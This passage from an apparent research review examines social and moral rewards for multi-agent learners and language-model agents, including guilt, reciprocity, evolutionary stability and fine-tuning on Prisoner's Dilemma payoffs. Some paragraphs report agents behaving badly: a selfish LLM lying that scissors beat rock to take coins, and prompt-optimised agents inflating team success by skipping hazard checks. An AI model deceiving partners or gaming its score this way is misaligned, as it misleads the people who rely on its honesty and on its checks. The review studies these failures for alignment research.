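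A patient partner could probably still exploit the switching agent a little. If the agent's cooperative policy cooperates 95 per cent of the time, it expects to earn 2.85 a round from a partner like itself. Each defection by the partner then adds 2.85 to the total and each cooperation subtracts 0.15, so a partner that defected once every twenty rounds would never reach the threshold of 5. A lower threshold would catch this, but would also punish honest mistakes.

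Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup where agents can zap each other out of play. The pair's total was 14 for two PPO learners, 18 for PPO with an always-cooperative agent and 16 for PPO with a switching agent. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The PPO learner cleaned more when its partner could switch, but the switching agent also attempted about twice as many zaps as the always-cooperative one. An agent can't clean while it is out of play, so punishing a partner this way also reduces the supply of apples.

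Morri and colleagues tested only two-player games, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a defector also hurts the other cleaners. Where the game allows it, agents can instead zap or fine the defector, or choose other partners. Preventing exploitation while still getting cooperation is hard. Jacq and colleagues had earlier designed a method to do both. According to Morri and colleagues, it mostly prevented exploitation, but produced cooperation only when several agents in the game used it.

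### Whether conditional concern is still empathy

Kong and colleagues describe LASE as a model of empathy. One objection is that an agent that helps only those who help it is reciprocating and has no empathy, but they cite brain research showing that people's empathy also depends on how others behave.

*Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, by Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006), reports an experiment in which sixteen men and sixteen women played a game. They could send money to two other players, who were actors. The experimenters tripled whatever anyone sent. One actor returned large amounts and the other small ones. Participants then lay in a brain scanner while the actors received painful electric shocks to the hand.

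In both men and women, brain areas involved in feeling pain responded when the fair player was in pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the response in one of these areas, the fronto-insular cortex, disappeared in men but fell only slightly, and not significantly, in women. A reward area was also more active in men, especially those who said they wanted revenge. Singer and colleagues note that the sex difference needs confirmation and that physical punishment may have suited men better than financial or psychological punishment would have. Because the study had so few participants, it is stronger evidence that empathy can depend on fairness than that men and women differ in this way.

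*Cooperative and Competitive Contextual Effects on Social Cognitive and Empathic Neural Responses* found a similar pattern in people. Empathic participants responded more to others' pain when cooperating with them than when competing, even though the people they were helping couldn't reciprocate.

These findings answer part of the objection, because they show that concern can depend on the relationship and still be concern. Singer and colleagues' participants saw the fair player in pain after the game was over, when they had nothing more to gain from that player. They were responding to the player's pain, even though their response depended on how the player had behaved.

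Other research suggests that reciprocity is a separate motive from empathy. Hein, Morishima and colleagues (2016), in *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives*, could predict which of the two motivated the same generous act from how brain regions influenced one another, but not from how active those regions were. According to the University of Zurich, where the researchers worked, prompting empathy increased generosity only in selfish people, while prompting reciprocity increased it only in people who were already generous.

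Some apparent kindness depends on the possibility of getting something in return. In the experiments in *Considerations of Mutual Exchange in Prosocial Decision-Making*, people helped another player only if they believed the other player had a chance to help them too.

One way to tell the two motives apart in a machine is to give it a partner that needs help but can't do anything for it, like the immobile partner in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game. A LASE agent would have no reason to feed this partner, because its gifts depend on how the partner's action changed its own return, and here no action makes any difference. LASE estimates how useful others are to it, not how they are doing, so its giving is better described as a return for help than as empathy.

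Morri and colleagues' agent comes closer to conditional empathy. A partner whose actions make no difference can't add to the running total, so the agent would stay in its cooperative mode, where it gives weight to its estimate of the partner's return. But the agent can't distinguish a partner that won't help from one that can't. If another robot's cleaning beam broke, the agent would detect only less cleaning than it expected, and would punish the robot as a defector.

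## Whether agents with social motives survive competition

An exploitable agent loses reward to its partner, and it may disappear if people copy the agents that earn the most. Even if agents can learn to cooperate, their social motives may not last under these conditions.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers call cooperation stable in three senses. Learning has settled when the agents' policies stop changing. Agents are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them would gain by changing only its own policy. A motive is evolutionarily stable when a population keeps it even though agents copy whoever is more successful and a few newcomers have a different one.

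In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents with a prosocial weight of 1 learn to cooperate, and neither can raise its prosocial reward by defecting. But a selfish newcomer gets 5 from each of them, while they get 3 from each other and 0 from the newcomer. If agents copy whoever has the higher payoff, selfishness spreads.

The social term guides what an agent does, but whether others copy the agent depends only on the game's own payoffs. Economists call this separation the indirect evolutionary approach. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies it to agents that play the equilibrium of their own subjective game while the parameter that shapes this game evolves. The usual model of copying is the replicator equation. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*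 (2026), this equation makes each strategy grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average.

Inequity-averse agents should do better than unconditional altruists if they can tell whom they are facing. With β above 0.4, they can earn 3 by cooperating with each other and 1 by defecting against selfish agents, while selfish agents earn 1 against everyone. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) found something similar with simulated language-model agents. When resources were scarce, agents that cooperated only with cooperators survived in three of four runs, but four runs can only show that this is possible. When agents couldn't see each other's moral types, these reciprocators sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost potential partners.

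### Guilt that lowers an agent's payoff

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017), guilt is a loss of actual payoff, whereas for the guilt-averse learners described earlier it was a penalty in the reward used for learning. Each agent has a guilt level g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 after each action the agent counts as wrong. When g reaches its threshold G, the agent can apologize or punish itself, which lowers g by 1 and its payoff by γ. It may also switch from defecting to cooperating. An agent with G = 0 reacts to its first defection, and one with an infinite G never reacts.

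In the simulations, 100 agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts Ω rounds. An agent compares its average payoff per round with another agent's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if that agent earned more. If the other agent averaged 1 point more, the chance of copying is 73 per cent. An agent very occasionally switches to a random strategy.

Pereira and colleagues first test unconditional guilt, which follows every defection. Suppose γ = 3 and the game lasts ten rounds, with the same payoffs as before. A guilt-prone agent defects once, loses 3 to guilt, and then cooperates. Two such agents earn 1 − 3 + 9 × 3 = 25 each. When a plain defector meets a guilt-prone agent, the defector earns 1 + 9 × 5 = 46 and the guilt-prone agent ends up with −2. Two defectors earn 10 each. Defecting therefore earns more whether guilt is common or rare, at any γ.

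Guilt does better when it is conditional, meaning that an agent feels guilty about defecting only if its partner cooperated or also punished itself for defecting. If the partner defects without guilt, the agent keeps defecting. The table shows total payoffs over ten rounds, again with γ = 3. The "pretender" punishes itself in the same circumstances but never stops defecting.

| Strategy | Against a plain defector | Against a pretender | Against a guilt-prone agent | Against an unconditional cooperator |
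|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defector | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Pretender | 10 | −20 | 16 | 20 |
| Conditionally guilt-prone | 10 | −2 | 25 | 29 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 0 | 27 | 30 |

Among guilt-prone agents, who earn 25 from each other, a plain defector earns only 10 and a pretender 16. But guilt has to be expensive enough. At γ = 1, a pretender would earn 36 from a guilt-prone agent, while two guilt-prone agents would earn 27 each. Pereira and colleagues show that guilt is more likely to replace either kind of defector than the reverse when

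(T + P − R − S)/2 < γ < (Ω − 1)(R − P)

which here means a γ between 1.5 and 18. Below this range, pretending is too cheap. Above it, guilt-prone agents lose more by punishing themselves than they gain from later cooperation. A higher threshold G narrows the range, because agents defect for longer before they feel guilty. With G = 5, the upper limit falls to 8, and two guilt-prone agents spend the first six rounds defecting.

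The table also shows why this cooperation isn't stable in the strict sense. An unconditional cooperator earns 27 from guilt-prone agents, 2 more than they earn from each other, because it never loses any payoff to guilt. Cooperators can therefore spread, and then plain defectors can exploit them. Guilt-prone agents can later return, since they earn as much against defectors as defectors do and more among themselves than defectors do. "Stable cooperation" in the paper's title is best read as a high average level of cooperation over time. In one simulation with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and γ = 1.1, the population spent about two thirds of its time guilt-prone and most of the rest defecting. Any γ between 1 and 9 satisfies the inequality in that game, but guilt was the most common strategy only up to about γ = 1.5.

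### When checking on others takes effort

Conditional guilt requires an agent to find out whether its partner is sorry. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, subtract an extra amount γₛ for this effort. They let conditional and unconditional guilt compete in the same population, and find that conditional guilt has the advantage over plain defection if

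γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(R − P)

In the ten-round example with γ = 3, γₛ must be below about 1.4.

The extra effort of checking for defectors creates another cycle. Once defectors are rare, checking is no longer worthwhile, so unconditional guilt replaces conditional guilt. Defectors then exploit the agents that don't check, and their return makes checking worthwhile again. When every agent could meet every other, unconditional guilt never became established, and conditional guilt did well only if checking took little effort.

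Guilt survived more easily when agents played with and copied only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this on a square grid of 900 agents and on networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had many connections. When checking reduced an agent's payoff only slightly and cooperation produced twice the payoff that the cooperator gave up, conditional guilt dominated the grid at values of γ from about 1 to 8. Unconditional guilt could also survive, especially on the networks with a few highly connected agents when cooperation was more beneficial. The journal version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, attributes guilt's survival to clusters of guilt-prone agents and cooperators, which shield their members from defectors.

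Guilt is only part of the reason cooperation survived, though. When the benefit was four times the cost, unconditional cooperators, which have no guilt, dominated the grid over a wide range of settings. Clustering can protect cooperation without guilt, but only if agents copy successful neighbours, as with the emotional agents on a grid.

### Apologies that others can believe

Pereira and colleagues assume that agents can always see whether a partner has punished itself. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, study what happens when some agents fake guilt. Their agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and in the main simulations each has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally making the wrong move in any round.

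A "grim trigger" player cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game, so one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. A guilt-prone player follows the same rule but apologizes for its own accidental defections and forgives a partner that apologizes. Each apology lowers its payoff by c. A faker defects and apologizes in every round, and each fake apology succeeds with probability p.

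If fake apologies always worked, a faker would earn 3 − c per round from a guilt-prone partner, while two guilt-prone players would earn about 2 each. The points deducted per apology, c, would then have to exceed 1 to deter fakers. A small risk of detection makes a much smaller deduction sufficient. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds on average, p is 0.95, and a failed apology ends trust permanently. A faker then keeps its partner's trust for about ten rounds and earns roughly 40 points in total before deductions for its apologies, no more than an honest player earns. Even a small c then leaves the faker worse off, because it loses those points repeatedly, while the honest player loses them only after an accident.

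Rosenstock and O'Connor measured how often populations with random starting mixtures ended up guilt-prone instead of defecting. In games of about 20 rounds, guilt evolved most often at a cost of 0.4, of those they tried, when fakes worked 95 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 when they worked 90 per cent. When fakes were less convincing, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, since honest players had to bear it and got little extra protection. Guilt did better when the cost was higher for fakers than for honest players, for instance because partners found fakers less convincing and demanded more from them.

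In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, unconditional defection is always evolutionarily stable. A lone guilt-prone player cooperates in the first round and gets nothing from a defector. Pereira and colleagues' agents avoid this loss by defecting first, which helps explain how guilt can spread in their model when it is initially rare. Rosenstock and O'Connor also combine apologizing and forgiving in a single strategy, and acknowledge that they don't explain how the two came to be linked.

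### Evolving the social reward of deep learners

In these models, evolution chooses among a few fixed strategies. The agents with evolved reward networks that Wang and colleagues tested in Cleanup and Harvest also learn, so they change on two timescales. Within and across episodes, each agent's policy network learns from its extrinsic reward plus a social term. Much more slowly, evolution changes the reward network that computes this term:

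u = vᵀ·σ(Wᵀf + b)

Here f is the list of all five agents' reward traces, starting with the agent's own, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, v and b are the evolved weights. A reward network can therefore evolve to immediately reward an action that tends to raise returns hundreds of steps later, which makes the policy easier to learn.

The researchers kept a population of 50 agents and drew five at random for each episode. At first, each agent had its own reward network, and evolution copied the networks of agents with high individual returns. In Cleanup, this worked no better than having no social term, which gave a return of about zero. In Harvest, it worked only moderately better.

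Suppose one of five agents has a reward network that makes it clean the river, so that it eats 100 apples and the other four eat 200 each. The network has raised the group's total from 0 to 900, but the agent that cleans gets the lowest return, so evolution based on individual returns discards its network and keeps those of the free riders.

Wang and colleagues solved this problem by ranking agents on their recent cooperativeness and having those of similar rank play each other, so cleaners benefited from other cleaners' work. Returns were very high, but only when the agents also had evolved social rewards. The method needs a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which is hard to find. In Harvest, the researchers counted an agent as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, but an agent that was bad at finding apples would also meet that criterion.

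The shared reward network worked without such grouping. Wang and colleagues evolved the reward networks as a separate population. In each episode, all five agents had different policies but used the same reward network. Evolution still selected policies by individual returns, but it selected reward networks by the group's total return. In the made-up case, the shared network would be scored on all 900 apples. Each reward network also had to work with many policies, because the policies paired with it kept changing.

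This is a good way to find a social reward that helps a group, but it doesn't show that the reward would survive competition from selfish agents. No agent could have a more selfish reward network than others in its group, so the free riding that defeated the individual networks could not arise in the same way.

### When people do the copying

Designed agents don't reproduce, but users and developers can create selection pressure by copying or replacing them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes this from competitive pressure, which can exist even when nothing adapts. A generous delivery robot could keep losing business to a selfish rival, but its motives would stay the same until someone retrained or replaced it.

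*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who choose assistants in this way. Each user picked one of three small language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models had already written strategies for each attitude as short programs. After a few games, each user compared payoffs with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. The table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the highest.

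| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pool | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes contributions from half the group | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some happen to contain only collective agents, which then earn enough for others to copy them. Wang and colleagues' grouping has a similar effect. In the common-pool game, however, group size also changes the incentive. The game doubles each contribution of 1 and divides it equally, so a contributor loses 0.5 in a group of four but 0.97 in a group of 64. The experiment can't separate the two effects. It also leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching assistants, both of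 which would slow the spread of selfish ones.

Unlike natural selection, developers can choose which motives are available to agents. A company that supplied every agent in a system could give them all the same social reward, much like the shared reward network. But if a rival then offered a selfish assistant that earned more for its user, individual agents would compete again.

Designers can also make guilt an internal penalty that does not reduce the user's payoff. Two conditionally guilt-prone agents would then earn 28 each in the ten-round game instead of 25. But pretending to feel guilt would not reduce payoffs either, and a pretender would earn 46 from a guilt-prone partner. Guilt-prone agents would therefore need some other protection, such as inspecting a partner's program before trusting it.

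## Moral rewards in mixed populations and in language models

An agent can also protect itself by choosing its partners, but only if its reward gives it a reason to avoid those who exploit it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let agents choose partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent had one of nine rewards, most of which represent a moral view or its opposite.

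### Nine rewards

The game's payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The selfish type learns from its own payoff. The table defines the other eight types.

| Prosocial type | Reward per game | Antisocial counterpart | Reward per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | sum of both players' payoffs | Anti-utilitarian | minus that sum |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in its last game | Malicious deontological | +5 for the same move |
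| Equality | 1 − (gap between the payoffs ÷ their sum) | Inequality | gap between the payoffs ÷ their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | Aggression | 5 for defecting |

These rewards replace the agent's own payoff instead of adding to it, which matters most for equality. An inequity-averse agent's reward still includes its own payoff, so it is higher when both players get 3 than when both get 1. An equality agent gets a reward of 1 in both cases and 0 if only one player defects, so its reward depends only on whether it makes the same move as its partner.

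The utilitarian reward is equivalent to a prosocial weight of 1. It makes cooperating worth 2 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The kindness and deontological rewards depend on moves, not payoffs. A kind agent would get its 5 points for cooperating even in a game where cooperating hurt its partner.

In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent sees the others' last moves and picks a partner. The two then play once, each knowing the other's last move. Agents use deep Q-learning for both decisions, with separate networks but the same reward. Each population has 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. The results below are averages over 20 runs.

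### Cooperation and exploitation

Cooperation was highest, at about 70 per cent, when the majority was utilitarian or kind. This figure mostly reflects the make-up of these populations, because ten of the 16 agents (63 per cent) had a utilitarian, kindness or deontological reward, and all three types learned to cooperate almost always.

With a deontological majority, cooperation was about 60 per cent. The deontological agents quickly learned to cooperate, but they mostly picked anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which defected against them. Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent penalized for defecting against cooperators is safest with a defector. The risk with a cooperator probably comes from exploration. Agents move at random 5 per cent of the time, and half of those moves are defections, so picking a cooperator reduces a deontological agent's reward by about 0.13 per game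 on average. Picking a defector doesn't reduce its reward, because the reward doesn't include the agent's own payoff of 0.

Deontological agents had the lowest payoffs of any type, and prosocial agents generally had lower payoffs than selfish and antisocial ones. If developers copied the agents with the highest payoffs, these moral rewards would therefore tend to disappear.

Adding the agent's own payoff to the deontological penalty should remove the reason to pick defectors, because the agent would then get 3 from mutual cooperation but at most 1 with a defector. In earlier work that Tennant and colleagues cite, partner choice led even purely selfish agents to cooperate, because they all preferred cooperative partners and so each had a reason to look cooperative. That incentive is weaker in a population where some agents prefer defectors.

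Equality agents cooperated less than the other prosocial types. When they were the majority, equal outcomes resulted from mutual defection as often as from mutual cooperation. Yet this was the only population in which the selfish agent kept cooperating often, in nearly 40 per cent of its games. With a utilitarian majority, its cooperation fell to 10 per cent, perhaps because a selfish agent has little reason to cooperate with partners that always cooperate. Equality agents may have sustained its cooperation, even though their reward doesn't favour cooperation, because they try to match their partner. If they expect the selfish agent to repeat its last move, they are more likely to cooperate after it cooperates.

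### Training a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used some of these rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model with about two billion parameters. The prompt contains the same payoff table as before, with the moves labelled "action1" and "action2", and both players' previous moves. It doesn't mention cooperation or the Prisoner's Dilemma. The question is always which action would achieve the highest score, so the model had to learn from the moral rewards to act against its instructions.

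Training used PPO for 1,000 episodes, with five random seeds per reward. The model played against either a tit-for-tat player or another language model that was also learning. In further runs, its partner always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. The model received a reward of −6 for any answer other than the two permitted labels.

| Reward | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
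| Own payoff | defects |
| −3 for defecting against a cooperator (deontological) | almost never defects against a cooperator, and mostly cooperates |
| Sum of both payoffs (utilitarian) | cooperates |
| Own payoff plus the deontological penalty | cooperates about half the time, and avoids defecting against a cooperator |

Results against the second language model were similar, though the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

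The selfish result is odd, because a learner that gives enough weight to future rewards does best by cooperating with tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues describe defection here as a classic Nash equilibrium, but it is the better choice only for a learner with a discount factor below 1/3. The model seems to have learned almost entirely from the immediate reward for each move, so it had little chance to discover that cooperating with a partner who reciprocates earns more reward over time.

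The researchers also tested whether the model could unlearn selfish play. They trained it on its own payoff for 500 episodes, then switched to a deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not to the level of models trained on a moral reward throughout. In later tests, the retrained models played much like those models, although they met the moral standards somewhat less well. They had only partly unlearned selfish play, perhaps because they had half as much moral training as the other models.

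### Language models with selfish partners

A language model trained to value the group's reward can be as exploitable as a smaller agent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in the Trust-and-Split game. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

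The best joint strategy is to be honest and give all the coins to the player who values them more, which averages 50 points each per round. If both players always ask for everything, they average 27.5. Models from several families all became greedy in this game and two others when they learned from their own reward.

The table shows points per round for versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The joint-reward agents learned from the sum of both players' rewards. The Advantage Alignment method trains agents to reciprocate.

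| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint-reward and joint-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint-reward and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and joint-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Compared with agents in a joint-reward pair, the selfish agent gained little by exploiting a joint-reward partner, but the partner lost about two thirds of its reward. If the joint-reward agent had asked for every coin when it valued the coins more than its partner did, and for none otherwise, it would have averaged 25 against a greedy partner. Its actual average of 17.5 suggests that it sometimes gave up coins even when it valued them more.

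Advantage Alignment changes the policy update, as Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents did, but the weight on the partner varies. The method replaces the agent's ordinary advantage, A_own, with

A_own + βγ·H·A_partner

where H is a running sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with older ones counting less, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose βγ is 1 and an action raises the partner's advantage by 1. If H is 2, the action gets 2 points of extra credit. If H is −2, it loses 2. The agent therefore learns to help its partner after good results and to hurt it after bad ones. This resembles the mood-dependent generosity of Collins and colleagues' Svoie agents, but here the agent has the same partner throughout, so its bad results are more likely to be that partner's doing.

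Piche and colleagues also ran the exploitability test. The selfish learner could not exploit the frozen Advantage Alignment agent and learned to cooperate with it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they hadn't trained for the game, it learned to take most of the coins, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

With Advantage Alignment, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages. The method was designed to increase the agent's own long-term reward, so its results are better evidence for learned reciprocity than for learned concern for others.

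### A motive or a rule

A model that cooperates after moral training may have learned to choose based on payoffs, or just to pick a familiar answer. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other games against a partner that moved at random, with the actions newly labelled "action3" and "action4". In Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. In Defective Coordination, the players get 1 each if both pick the action labelled as cooperation, 4 each if both pick the other action, and nothing if their choices differ.

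The table gives the average joint payoff from each choice, calculated from the payoffs of the games.

| Game | Model picks "cooperate" | Model picks "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model almost always picked "cooperate" in all five games. Defective Coordination is the only game that clearly distinguishes always cooperating from pursuing the joint payoff, and there the model's choices lost the pair an average of 3 points per round. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the Prisoner's Dilemma alone biased the model towards cooperating regardless of its moral goal.

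The deontological model's behaviour carried over better. It almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, in any of the games. But this norm refers only to moves, so a model can follow it without considering payoffs. In Defective Coordination, following it can keep both players at 1 point when they could have had 4.

Other tests suggest that the models relied on the labels and their order. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model looked cooperative and the moral ones looked worse, because each kept choosing its usual label. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, but reversing only one made little difference. Behaviour was also similar when sentences replaced the table. In a prompt about cleaning a shared house, with no payoffs, choices were closer to random, although the moral models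 still leaned towards cooperation.

The models unsurprisingly learned little about payoffs, since every training prompt contained the same payoff table and a model could earn the full reward without using it.

Results from larger models are mixed. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, rewarded a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model for both its payoff and the morality of its moves. Its choices in written ethical scenarios improved slightly, from 0.048 to 0.035 on a scale where lower is better, but its accuracy on questions about right and wrong fell from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent. Training on payoffs alone had almost no effect on either score.

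*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used worked examples instead of rewards. The examples came from a formula that gives half the weight to the agent's own payoff and half to what it would earn if its partner acted the same way. These examples clearly changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but it sometimes did not choose the best action given its stated beliefs. The model may have learned typical choices from the examples without fully learning the formula.

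Changing a cue that happens to predict success can reveal this kind of shortcut. In an experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), agents could give up some reward to uncover a hidden hazard and warn a teammate. An automatic method rewrote the prompt of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise a score that included team success. Success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the agents almost stopped checking for hazards. The most attractive option had always been the dangerous one, so they could succeed by avoiding it. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent in one version and zero in another. The experiment optimized prompts rather than training agents with a social reward, but the same kind of test would work for both.

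Researchers could change the partner's payoffs for a model trained in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Normally, the partner gets 3 or 4 if the model picks "cooperate" and 0 or 1 if it picks "defect". The changed game would swap these pairs of payoffs but keep the model's own payoffs and the labels the same.

| What the model has learned | Choice in the usual game | Choice in the changed game |
|---|---|---|
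| To pick "cooperate" | cooperate | cooperate |
| To maximize its own payoff | defect | defect |
| To maximize the joint payoff | cooperate | defect |

Only a model whose choices depend on its partner's payoff would switch. The researchers would also need to vary the labels, layout and wording, and use games that were not in the training data. Testing whether the model switches is fair for a utilitarian reward but not for a kindness or deontological one, because those reward the moves themselves. A model trained on them that keeps cooperating in the changed game has learned what its designers rewarded, even though cooperating now hurts its partner.
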